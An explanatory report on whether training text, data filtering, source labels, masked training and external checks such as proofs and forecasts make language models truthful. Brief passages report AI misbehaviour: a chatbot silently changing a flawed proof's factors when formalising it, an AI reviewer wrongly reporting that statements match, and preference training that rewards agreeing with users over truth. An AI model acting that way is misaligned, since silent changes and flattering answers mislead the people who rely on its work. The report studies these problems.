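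Training might teach a language model either to predict the labeller's opinion or to report the crack itself. Predicting the opinion may require little further learning, because pretraining has already taught the model to predict what people write. But a model that represents the crack directly could report it without also working out what a labeller would notice. The outcome could differ between models and subjects, and a high score on the labelled cases does not show which policy the model has learned.

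The same ambiguity affects the finetuning experiment of Joshi and colleagues. They define truthful text as text that agrees with facts most experts in a field accept, which is a sensible standard for a test. But a model trained to give such answers could have learned either to tell the truth or to answer as a careful expert would. In either case it would correct the myth about knuckles, and its answers would differ only on questions where the experts are wrong. Probes trained on human labels have the same problem, and probes trained without labels may detect Alice's opinion instead.

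With a period model, researchers can look for cases where the two policies disagree, because they know things that the writers of the training text did not. They could train a probe on statements that an expert in 1913 would have labelled correctly, then apply it to questions that scientists settled later. If the probe gave the modern answer on many of these questions, and no later text had leaked into the corpus, it would probably be tracking more than the opinion of the time. If it gave the 1913 answer, the result would be harder to interpret, because the old text might not contain enough evidence for the model to reach a better one.

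## Changing the training text

A model may learn to predict what people believe instead of what is true, so developers often try to improve the text before training. They can leave pages out, label them, include them as context without training the model to predict them, or write new ones. Every method depends on someone's judgement about which text is good, and mistakes in that judgement affect what the model learns.

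### Quality filters

A web crawl contains far more pages than developers want, so they use software to choose which to keep. In a common method, the developer collects admired text, such as encyclopaedia articles and books, and a random sample of web pages. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, then scores every page in the crawl by how closely its wording resembles the admired text. The developer keeps the pages with high scores.

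This procedure does not check claims. A page listing three moons for Mars can have the same vocabulary and sentence structure as one listing the correct two, so both get nearly the same score. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues applied the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favoured newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to factual accuracy.

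A filter for style can still raise accuracy if careful writers also tend to be right. Suppose a filter keeps 27 of the 30 reference works in the earlier example of 100 documents, but only 14 of the 70 casual pages. About 30 of the 41 remaining documents, or 73%, are right, up from 49.5%. But if a propagandist adds 20 false pages in encyclopaedic prose and the filter keeps 18 of them, the share that is right falls to 51%.

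Developers also filter for properties other than quality. Dolma's curators used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025, *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*). Because the classifier scores toxicity rather than truth, a politely worded falsehood would also pass. Less is public about commercial corpora. Several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content by August 2025, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked.

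### Removing a subject

O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the most thorough public tests of what filtering can achieve. They wanted to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Pages with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, stayed in without further review.
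2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the pages that the first stage had flagged.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged page, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

When the filtered models completed answers without seeing a list of options, they did no better than chance on the removed subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The models also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is over ten times as much training as models with safeguards added in post-training resisted.

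However, the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. They did well on a test that supplied a passage containing each answer. Filtering out propaganda would probably have a similar limit. Removing a false article from the corpus would not protect an assistant that later finds it through live search.

Falsehoods are also harder to find than a subject such as virology, because a false claim and its correction use the same words. A search for "knuckles" and "arthritis" would flag both the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis and the article that refutes it. If a developer removed both, the model would have no direct evidence on the question.

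O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. A story that one propaganda network invented resembles such precise knowledge, at least until other sites repeat it. A popular misconception is also a precise claim, but it appears in casual conversation across the web, so a filter would have to catch far more pages.

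### Source labels

Developers can instead keep the weaker pages and tell the model where each page came from. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial corpora that were seven-eighths junk. When the junk resembled random facts, models stored much less useful knowledge per parameter, unless they trained for much longer. Adding a special token to the useful documents reduced this loss. With the token, a model that saw each useful fact 300 times stored about as much per parameter as a model that saw it 100 times in a corpus without junk.

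The token had no built-in meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which sources are rich in knowledge and learn more from them, and they suggest adding a domain name such as wikipedia.org to every document. But random junk is an easy case because it contains no pattern to learn. If a propaganda site tells a consistent story, a label might help a model learn that story just as efficiently.

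In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages with each page's address in front of its text. They left the addresses out near the end of pretraining so that the models would also work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Adding a suitable address to the user's prompt improved performance further and reduced harmful output. The researchers did not repeat their training runs, and they do not know why the method works.

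A model can infer much about a page's source from its style, so labeling the page with its web address helps most when the style is misleading. The developer records the address when downloading the page, so a forger who copies the prose and footnotes of a reference work cannot copy its address. This protection fails if a false claim gets onto a trusted site, as when Wikipedia articles cite the Pravda network.

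Labels may also weaken a model's ability to infer a text's source. Clues such as footnotes normally help a model predict text, but they add nothing if a label already identifies the type of page. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a similar effect in artificial languages built from formal grammars. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short extract, but caught up when the extract was longer. This could matter for assistants, since many users ask short questions with few clues about the kind of source they want.

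Labelling pages with their addresses does not establish which source is right. If the user supplies an address, the model's answer reflects what that source would probably say. Otherwise, the answer depends on how the model generalises from all the labelled pages.

### Reading without imitating

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict every token it reads. Wang and colleagues separate reading from prediction by marking some tokens as risky. The model can use the marked tokens as context for later ones, but it gets no reward for predicting them. If $U$ is the set of unmarked tokens and $M$ the set of marked ones, the loss is

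$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in U} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in M} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\bigr)$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. In the masked version $\lambda$ is 0, so the marked tokens contribute nothing to the loss. In the "unlikelihood" version $\lambda$ is 1, and the loss rises when the model gives a marked token a high probability.

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Many people think that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but studies have found no link". A developer could mark only the myth. The model would then learn to write the correction after reading the myth, with no direct training to write the myth.

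Wang and colleagues tested toxic text rather than false claims. They continued the pretraining of OLMo 1B, a small open model, on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit threads that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. They measured how toxic the model's output was and how well a probe could use its activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of the method improved recognition more than ordinary training on the same threads did, and the output was much less toxic. The unlikelihood version was also slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, so penalising tokens can suppress ordinary writing that resembles them.

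A second experiment tested something closer to factual knowledge. The researchers finetuned the model on facts about invented authors, marking the authors' names, and then asked it questions about those authors.

| Training | Answers that contained an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
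| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. The models trained on marked text learned most of what the ordinary model learned about the authors, but rarely named them.

A developer who marks a false claim in the training text could miss the details that follow from it. In a page about baking cakes at 450°F, they might mark the temperature but not the advice about shorter baking times and heavier tins. The model could then learn the details of the false story without its central claim. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on planted documents containing a false claim, the models' answers changed even on tasks that involved the claim only indirectly, so a developer should probably mark a falsehood's consequences as well.

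The method also needs accurate marks. Suppose a classifier marks 90% of the wrong answers in the 100 documents and 5% of the right ones. About 47 right answers and 5 wrong ones remain as prediction targets. A model that matches those targets would be right about 90% of the time, up from 49.5%. But on a shared error, the classifier may mark the correct answers instead.

### Rewriting and adding documents

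A developer who can identify a false sentence could replace it with a true one, or add new documents that state the truth. Anthropic added stories about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training text to change its behavior, and the same approach could target its factual answers. The experiments with planted claims suggest this can work, because a model that learns a false claim from thousands of consistent documents should learn a true one at least as easily.

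Adding corrections is hard to do at scale. Slocum and colleagues used roughly 20 million tokens per claim. At that rate, correcting 100,000 mistakes would add about 2 trillion tokens, two thirds of the size of Dolma. Fewer documents might be enough, especially for claims the model already rates as plausible, but someone would still have to find the mistakes.

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried rewriting documents to teach their filtered models false biology, hoping to strengthen the models' ignorance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two versions of the documents on the removed subject, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that altered the text radically. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining.

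Training on the false documents had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit shortcuts in the multiple-choice questions. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to create a coherent set of false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues succeeded with documents that all described the same invented world, which fits this explanation. An editor who corrects errors has an advantage, because true statements agree with each other without coordination.

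Correcting the training text requires deciding what is true. Experts could check a small collection, but a modern corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, so in practice a language model would do the editing. Suppose that 60 of 100 pages repeat a misconception and 40 give the true answer, and that the model rewrites 90% of the pages that contradict its own answer. The true answer's share rises from 40% to 94% if the model's answer is correct, but falls to 4% if the model's answer is the misconception.

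The second outcome is worse than leaving the corpus alone. In the original text, footnotes or other signs may have set the 40 accurate pages apart. Someone who later discovered the error could then still get the true answer from the model, as in sense (c). Rewriting removes most of that information to make one answer dominant. An editor in 1850 who followed majority medical opinion would have "corrected" John Snow's 1849 argument that contaminated water spreads cholera.

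Models trained on the rewritten corpus would also tend to share the editor's mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are right. Using several editors would help only if they had learned from different evidence. Labeling and masking carry less of this risk, because accurate pages that contradict the majority stay in the corpus and a developer can revise the labels and masks later.

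### Learning to recognise falsehoods

Even if an editor removed every lie and myth from the training text without error, a model trained on that text might be worse at recognising them, and users will certainly present it with some.

The best evidence comes from experiments with toxic language. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their model on only the harmless sentences from the Reddit threads, and it did not become better at recognising toxicity. Adding more toxic text improved recognition in both ordinary and masked training. Maini and colleagues, whose work O'Brien and colleagues discuss, filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. One proposed explanation is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it.

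There is weak evidence of the same effect for false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues' small network needed at least a few false passages to learn to separate truthful text from random text. But their simplified version needed none, so the need for false examples may depend on the network's design.

To reject the claim that Mars has three moons, a model mainly needs to know that it has two, which a corpus of true statements can teach. To recognise a familiar hoax, or to understand why someone believes it, the model also needs to have read about the hoax. A corpus without false assertions could still describe hoaxes and myths, since "Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is a true sentence. But it would leave out the myth as its believers write it, with their sources and tone.

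Some of this ability can come from later training. Wang and colleagues' models all became better at recognising toxicity after they were trained to follow instructions, including the model with the least exposure to toxic text. No experiment here measures how well a model trained without false claims would recognise them, so the case for keeping falsehoods in a corpus rests partly on analogy. The case is strongest for pages that a developer can label or mask.

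### A corpus with no false sentences

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-trained base model would still invent some facts even if an editor removed every false assertion, so that the corpus satisfied sense (a). These plausible falsehoods are usually called "hallucinations."

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule, such as a person's birthday or what a woman had for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated. Roughly, this means that the pieces of information the model produces with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in natural text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities.

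The argument relies on the Good–Turing estimate, a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose five of ten birthday notices are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are about two different local people. Two of the ten notices, or 20%, are about someone who appears only once. The estimated probability that the next notice will be about someone not in the sample is therefore also 20%. Ten notices are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well for large samples.

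A calibrated model has to allow for people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. If 20% of new birthday notices would give such birthdays, about 20% of the birthdays the model states should also be absent from the corpus. But the model has no basis for picking the correct ones, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ a measure of miscalibration. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

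$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million true answers about birthdays, 20 million of them about people whose birthday appears only once. Then $s$ is 20%, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%. A calibrated model, with $\delta$ near zero, gives a false birthday at least 18.0% of the time when questions come up as often as they do in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a suitable training method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the once-seen share.

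Most of the errors are about obscure people. Einstein's birthday appears often enough for a model to learn it, so the formula gives no reason to expect mistakes about him. Replying "I don't know" would avoid the errors, but a model that matches its corpus gives that reply only as often as it appears in the corpus, where a date nearly always follows "was born on".

The theorem does not cover facts that appear many times or follow from rules. Kalai and Vempala point out that published articles usually appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, so invented references need another explanation. Arithmetic follows rules that a good enough model could learn. Kalai and colleagues treat errors from poor models separately from errors about arbitrary facts, and the errors of Krestnikov's smallest model probably belong to the first group.

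Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, stress that the original theorem has no notion of truth beyond the text. A "fact" is any statement the source of the corpus could produce, and a hallucination is any statement it could not. If the source sometimes produced lies, a model that repeated them would count as factual. The theorem therefore measures inconsistency with the training distribution. In the ideal corpus, where every statement from the source is true, this inconsistency is also a failure to match reality.

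Das and Srivastava also show that, under similar assumptions, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that a larger corpus alone does not remove the problem. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Their main assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but not when known facts point to a new one, as Mercury's orbit pointed to a flaw in Newton's theory.

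Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between rare facts and invented statements. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on true statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of invented statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below that share, which is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

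Miao and Kearns then reduced the rate of invented facts by deliberately making the model less well calibrated. They repeated 5% of the training examples ten times late in the finetuning of T5-Small, a small language model. The rate of invented facts fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. Without the repetition, accuracy would have continued to improve slowly. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased the rate of invented facts, but repeating them at the start lowered it by 8% to 10%. They warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

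This result complicates the case for removing duplicates. Copies make one writer's claim count several times, so removing them makes a corpus a better guide when documents disagree. But it also leaves more facts that are mentioned only once, and a base model produces made-up alternatives to those facts. Repeating selected documents would help only if the developer already knew that they were true.

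A finished assistant can invent facts less often than its base model. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never invents them, because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Post-training can reduce a real model's inventions by teaching it to decline to answer more often, though this makes it somewhat less well calibrated. Many of the tests that developers use to compare models discourage declining. A correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get none, so a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

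## Checks that come from outside the text

Every edit to a training corpus depends on somebody's judgement of what is true. Developers can also have a model write answers and reward those that pass a check. If the result of the check depends on the thing the answer describes, such as a bridge, a theorem or an election, facts can change the model's parameters even when the corpus is wrong about them.

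### How a reward changes an answer

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and a reward function scores each one. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the next step for a model that writes four answers at a time. The software subtracts the average reward of the group from each answer's reward:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j$$

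Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $k$ is the number of answers. Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose again that every astronomy page in a corpus gives Mars three moons, but an astronomer with a telescope scores the model's answers. If one of four answers is "two", it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so $A$ is 0.75 for the true answer and −0.25 for each of the others. If all four answers are "three", every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that gives "two" a probability of 1% will write it at least once in about 4% of groups of four. If the probability is one in a million, this happens in about one group in 250,000. Even a perfect check may therefore be slow to correct an error that almost everyone shares, because pretraining determines which answers the model tries.

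The table lists five kinds of check, ordered from the least to the most direct contact with the facts. Its example is whether a bridge is sound.

| Check | What could earn a reward | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | A rater finds the answer convincing | The rater shares a common mistake about bridges |
| Retrieved document | The answer agrees with a published inspection report | The report repeats the contractor's lie |
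| Executed code or checked proof | Software confirms that the safe load follows from the stated dimensions | The stated dimensions leave out the crack |
| Resolved forecast | The model thought a closure within a year unlikely, and the bridge stayed open | Officials kept a cracked bridge open |
| Measurement | An ultrasound scan agrees with the answer | The scanner was faulty or missed the damaged section |

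### Human ratings

Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then reward the assistant for answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If 70% of raters prefer an answer that repeats a myth, the reward model fits their choices best when the myth scores $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the correction. More raters from the same population would measure this gap more precisely but would not close it.

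Raters' answers also may not reflect their own opinions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so they did not cancel out as random errors mostly would. The figures concern judgements of harm, and people may rate plain factual claims more consistently.

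Some biases in preference data can make a model's answers less truthful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such data can favour agreement with the user over truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the data's common errors, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that standard training can magnify small biases of this kind.

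Expert raters can do better, since an engineer who has inspected many bridges knows things that may not be in the corpus. But no rater can reward a model for reporting a crack that she cannot detect. This is the central problem in eliciting latent knowledge.

### Retrieved documents

A developer can reward an assistant for answers that agree with documents it retrieves, for example through live search. This works well when the documents are close to the facts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes a forecasting program that read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. The article's author works with the company that built the program.

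Most web pages are far removed from the events they describe, and a web search can return the same misconceptions and planted stories that are in the training text.

A model can also copy an opinion from its prompt. In one test, GPT-4.5 forecast events after seeing prices from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but it takes the figure from the test's organisers. A market price summarises what traders believe, so a model that copies it also copies their mistakes.

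Good documents do not guarantee good answers either. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) is about small models that reason at length and still produce claims their documents do not support.

### Executed code and checked proofs

A computer can run a model's program on test cases and reward the model for correct output. The reward doesn't depend on whether a person finds the program convincing, but someone still has to choose the tests, and a faulty program can pass them. For example, a program meant to sort any list could pass three tests by storing the three sorted lists.

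A proof covers every case, and software can check each step. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A model can therefore try thousands of arguments and get a reward only for those that work.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced, states that the infinitely many non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, which left infinitely many unchecked.

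The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
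4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The first of these relies on people reading a short statement and the definitions behind it, not millions of lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. A later article, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, claims that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the code states the right problem, but the certification describes that step.

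### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean does not check that a formal statement means what its author intended. *FaithSieve* (2026) explains that a translation into Lean may drop an assumption, reverse an implication or substitute an easier claim. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that its system sometimes produced valid proofs of theorems weaker than the intended ones.

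In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 201 main results from 173 of OpenAI's Lean projects. One paper claims that a two-dimensional geometric object with certain properties exists, but the formal version never requires the object to be two-dimensional, so it proves a weaker claim. OpenAI's notes disclose the omission, yet an AI reviewer with access to the whole project reported that the two versions matched. *MechAlign* is preliminary and gives no overall error rate.

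People miss such differences too. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test with 227 textbook statements, the majority of human reviewers accepted at least three translations that turned out to be unfaithful.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the file might conclude that the written proof was sound.

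Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under these equations. To control $m$ derivatives of a certain solution, the written proof uses $m+4$ derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs $m+5$. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, but argue that it does not verify the written proof. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

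Outsiders have checked some of these results much more thoroughly than others. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* covers another Navier–Stokes claim, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* covers OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts.

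| Result | Who claims it | Outside checks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof | No person has read all of it |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI | Bastounis and colleagues accept the formal theorem | Whether the written proof is correct |
| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | None reported | A data file needed for the check is missing |
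| Yang–Mills theory, first part of the problem | OpenAI | Five physicists convened by OpenAI approved the formal statement | OpenAI has not published the written proof |
| 722 manuscripts on many problems | OpenAI | Shen and colleagues made a preliminary review of 201 formal results | Many statements still need expert review |

These are all facts about mathematics. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations allow it would reveal a limit of the equations. Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's proof because its predictions agreed with measurements.

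### Resolved forecasts

A model that forecasts an event cannot copy the outcome from its corpus, provided that nothing in its training or its searches comes from after the event. Once the outcome is known, developers can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If events of this kind happen with frequency $q$, the expected score is

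$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Like the pretraining loss, the right-hand side has one term for unavoidable uncertainty and another for the distance from a target. Here the target is how often the events happen, rather than how often people write that they will. Suppose commentators give a 90% chance to events that occur 60% of the time. A model that repeats their forecast scores 0.33 on average, while one that answers 60% scores 0.24.

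In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this kind of reward on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model could search for pages published before each question's cutoff date. Its calibration, the match between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, improved by 30% to 40%. It also learned to search less, from 3.8 attempts per forecast to 2.25. It scored 0.254 on 265 questions, using a variant of the Brier score in which lower is better, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. That lead is too small to mean much, and the new model's developers ran the comparison.

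Few outcomes are available for training, and most of them come soon after the forecast. The main training set in *AlphaBet* (2026) has 1,028 events, with a median wait of eight days between forecast and outcome. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model every day on questions that should resolve the next day, and discards those whose answers it cannot retrieve in time. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) added 90,000 synthetic questions to 10,000 real ones. A model trained this way gets plenty of feedback about next week's news but none about the effects of a pension reform over thirty years.

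Rewards for forecasting also usually depend on text. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) builds training questions from daily news, so a mistaken report can produce a mistaken reward. If a question is resolved by a defence ministry's announcement, the model learns to predict the announcement, whether or not the ministry is telling the truth.

### Forecasting tournaments

Public tournaments provide better evidence than developers' own tests, because an organiser sets the questions and scores every entrant on them. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value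 for the best system was 0.41, which gives little reason to reject equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. The p-values for the other leading systems were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from them. The institute acknowledges this and plans a new round with superforecasters. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and revision are central to their usual method.

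AI forecasters have also made recent progress in other contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led the bots by about 20 points in a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. According to Telling the Future, such wins are closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head tests.

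The market price summarises the crowd's opinion, so it is the most relevant comparison for shared error. Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August in *The copier line*. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown, and none reliably beat it. The best systems have therefore probably caught up with informed human opinion on these questions, but there is little evidence yet that they can tell when that opinion is wrong.

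### Measurements and experiments

Some forecasts can be checked against measurements. Half of ForecastBench's question types come from regularly updated data series, such as economic statistics and share prices. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that such questions may favour machines, which can look up a lot of data and calculate how often something has happened before.

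An experiment can do more, because the investigator chooses what to observe. In the 1850s, some people blamed cholera on bad air and others on contaminated water. Both theories predicted more deaths in poor, crowded districts near the Thames. John Snow compared households in the same streets that bought water from different companies. They breathed the same air, but far more people died in the homes whose water came from a polluted stretch of the river. A model rewarded for predicting deaths by district could have done well with either theory, but it would have needed the water theory to predict the result of Snow's comparison.

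Measurements still contain errors. An instrument may be faulty, a sample may be unrepresentative, and a small trial may give a wrong result by chance. Experiments also cost much more than running code, which limits how many a developer can use to provide rewards.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Most questions people ask can't be checked automatically. Developers hope that training on mathematics and code teaches habits that help elsewhere, such as testing an assumption or noticing a contradiction. The evidence is mixed on whether this training improves factual accuracy.

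*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with the models they were built from on two tests of factual recall. Accuracy rose in models trained first on worked examples of reasoning and then with verifiable rewards, but results varied for models with only part of this training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that false answers rose dramatically on three other tests, including TruthfulQA, after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning texts.

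The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, reported better factual recall after post-training, but the model was also among those that gave more false answers in the less favourable study. The same training may affect recall of facts and resistance to misconceptions differently. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, concludes that growing evidence suggests that reasoning models make more false statements, but notes that this is disputed for models given the full sequence of training. It also cites evidence that more time to reason does not reliably improve factual accuracy.

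One suspected cause is that most rewards depend only on the final answer. If a model reaches the right answer through a false step, the reward strengthens that step too. In the less favourable study, researchers read through the errors and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. Nearly all the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

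These tests all have answer keys, which disputed history and many rare medical questions lack. Better reasoning might still help, since a model could notice that a chronicle reports more deaths in a town than the town had inhabitants. But it could not tell by reasoning alone whether the only surviving chronicle is a forgery.

Suppose journals describe 12 patients with a rare disease, of whom nine died, and doctors are four times as likely to publish a fatal case as a non-fatal one. Correct arithmetic on the published cases gives a death rate of 75%, but the actual rate is about 43%. Training on mathematics would help a model correct the rate if it knew about the publication bias, but would not reveal how large the bias was.

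Even within forecasting, skill on one kind of question does not always carry over to another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a test about a year earlier found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers could test whether forecasting skill carries over to medicine by asking AI systems about difficult cases before a biopsy or a later test settles the diagnosis.

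### Can text correct itself?

One view is that a large corpus already contains enough evidence about the world, such as the measurements of Mercury's orbit, for the errors in it to be detected. The Yang–Mills proof supports this view. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so much of what the model needed had been in print for decades.

On the opposing view, only contact with the world can expose an error everyone shares. Increasingly Unclear's *AI in the wild* quotes the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who imagine AI systems trained on the human thought of different eras. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might explain them through Newton's mechanics. Silver and Sutton argue that moving beyond each way of thinking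 "required interaction with the real world", through experiments and observation.

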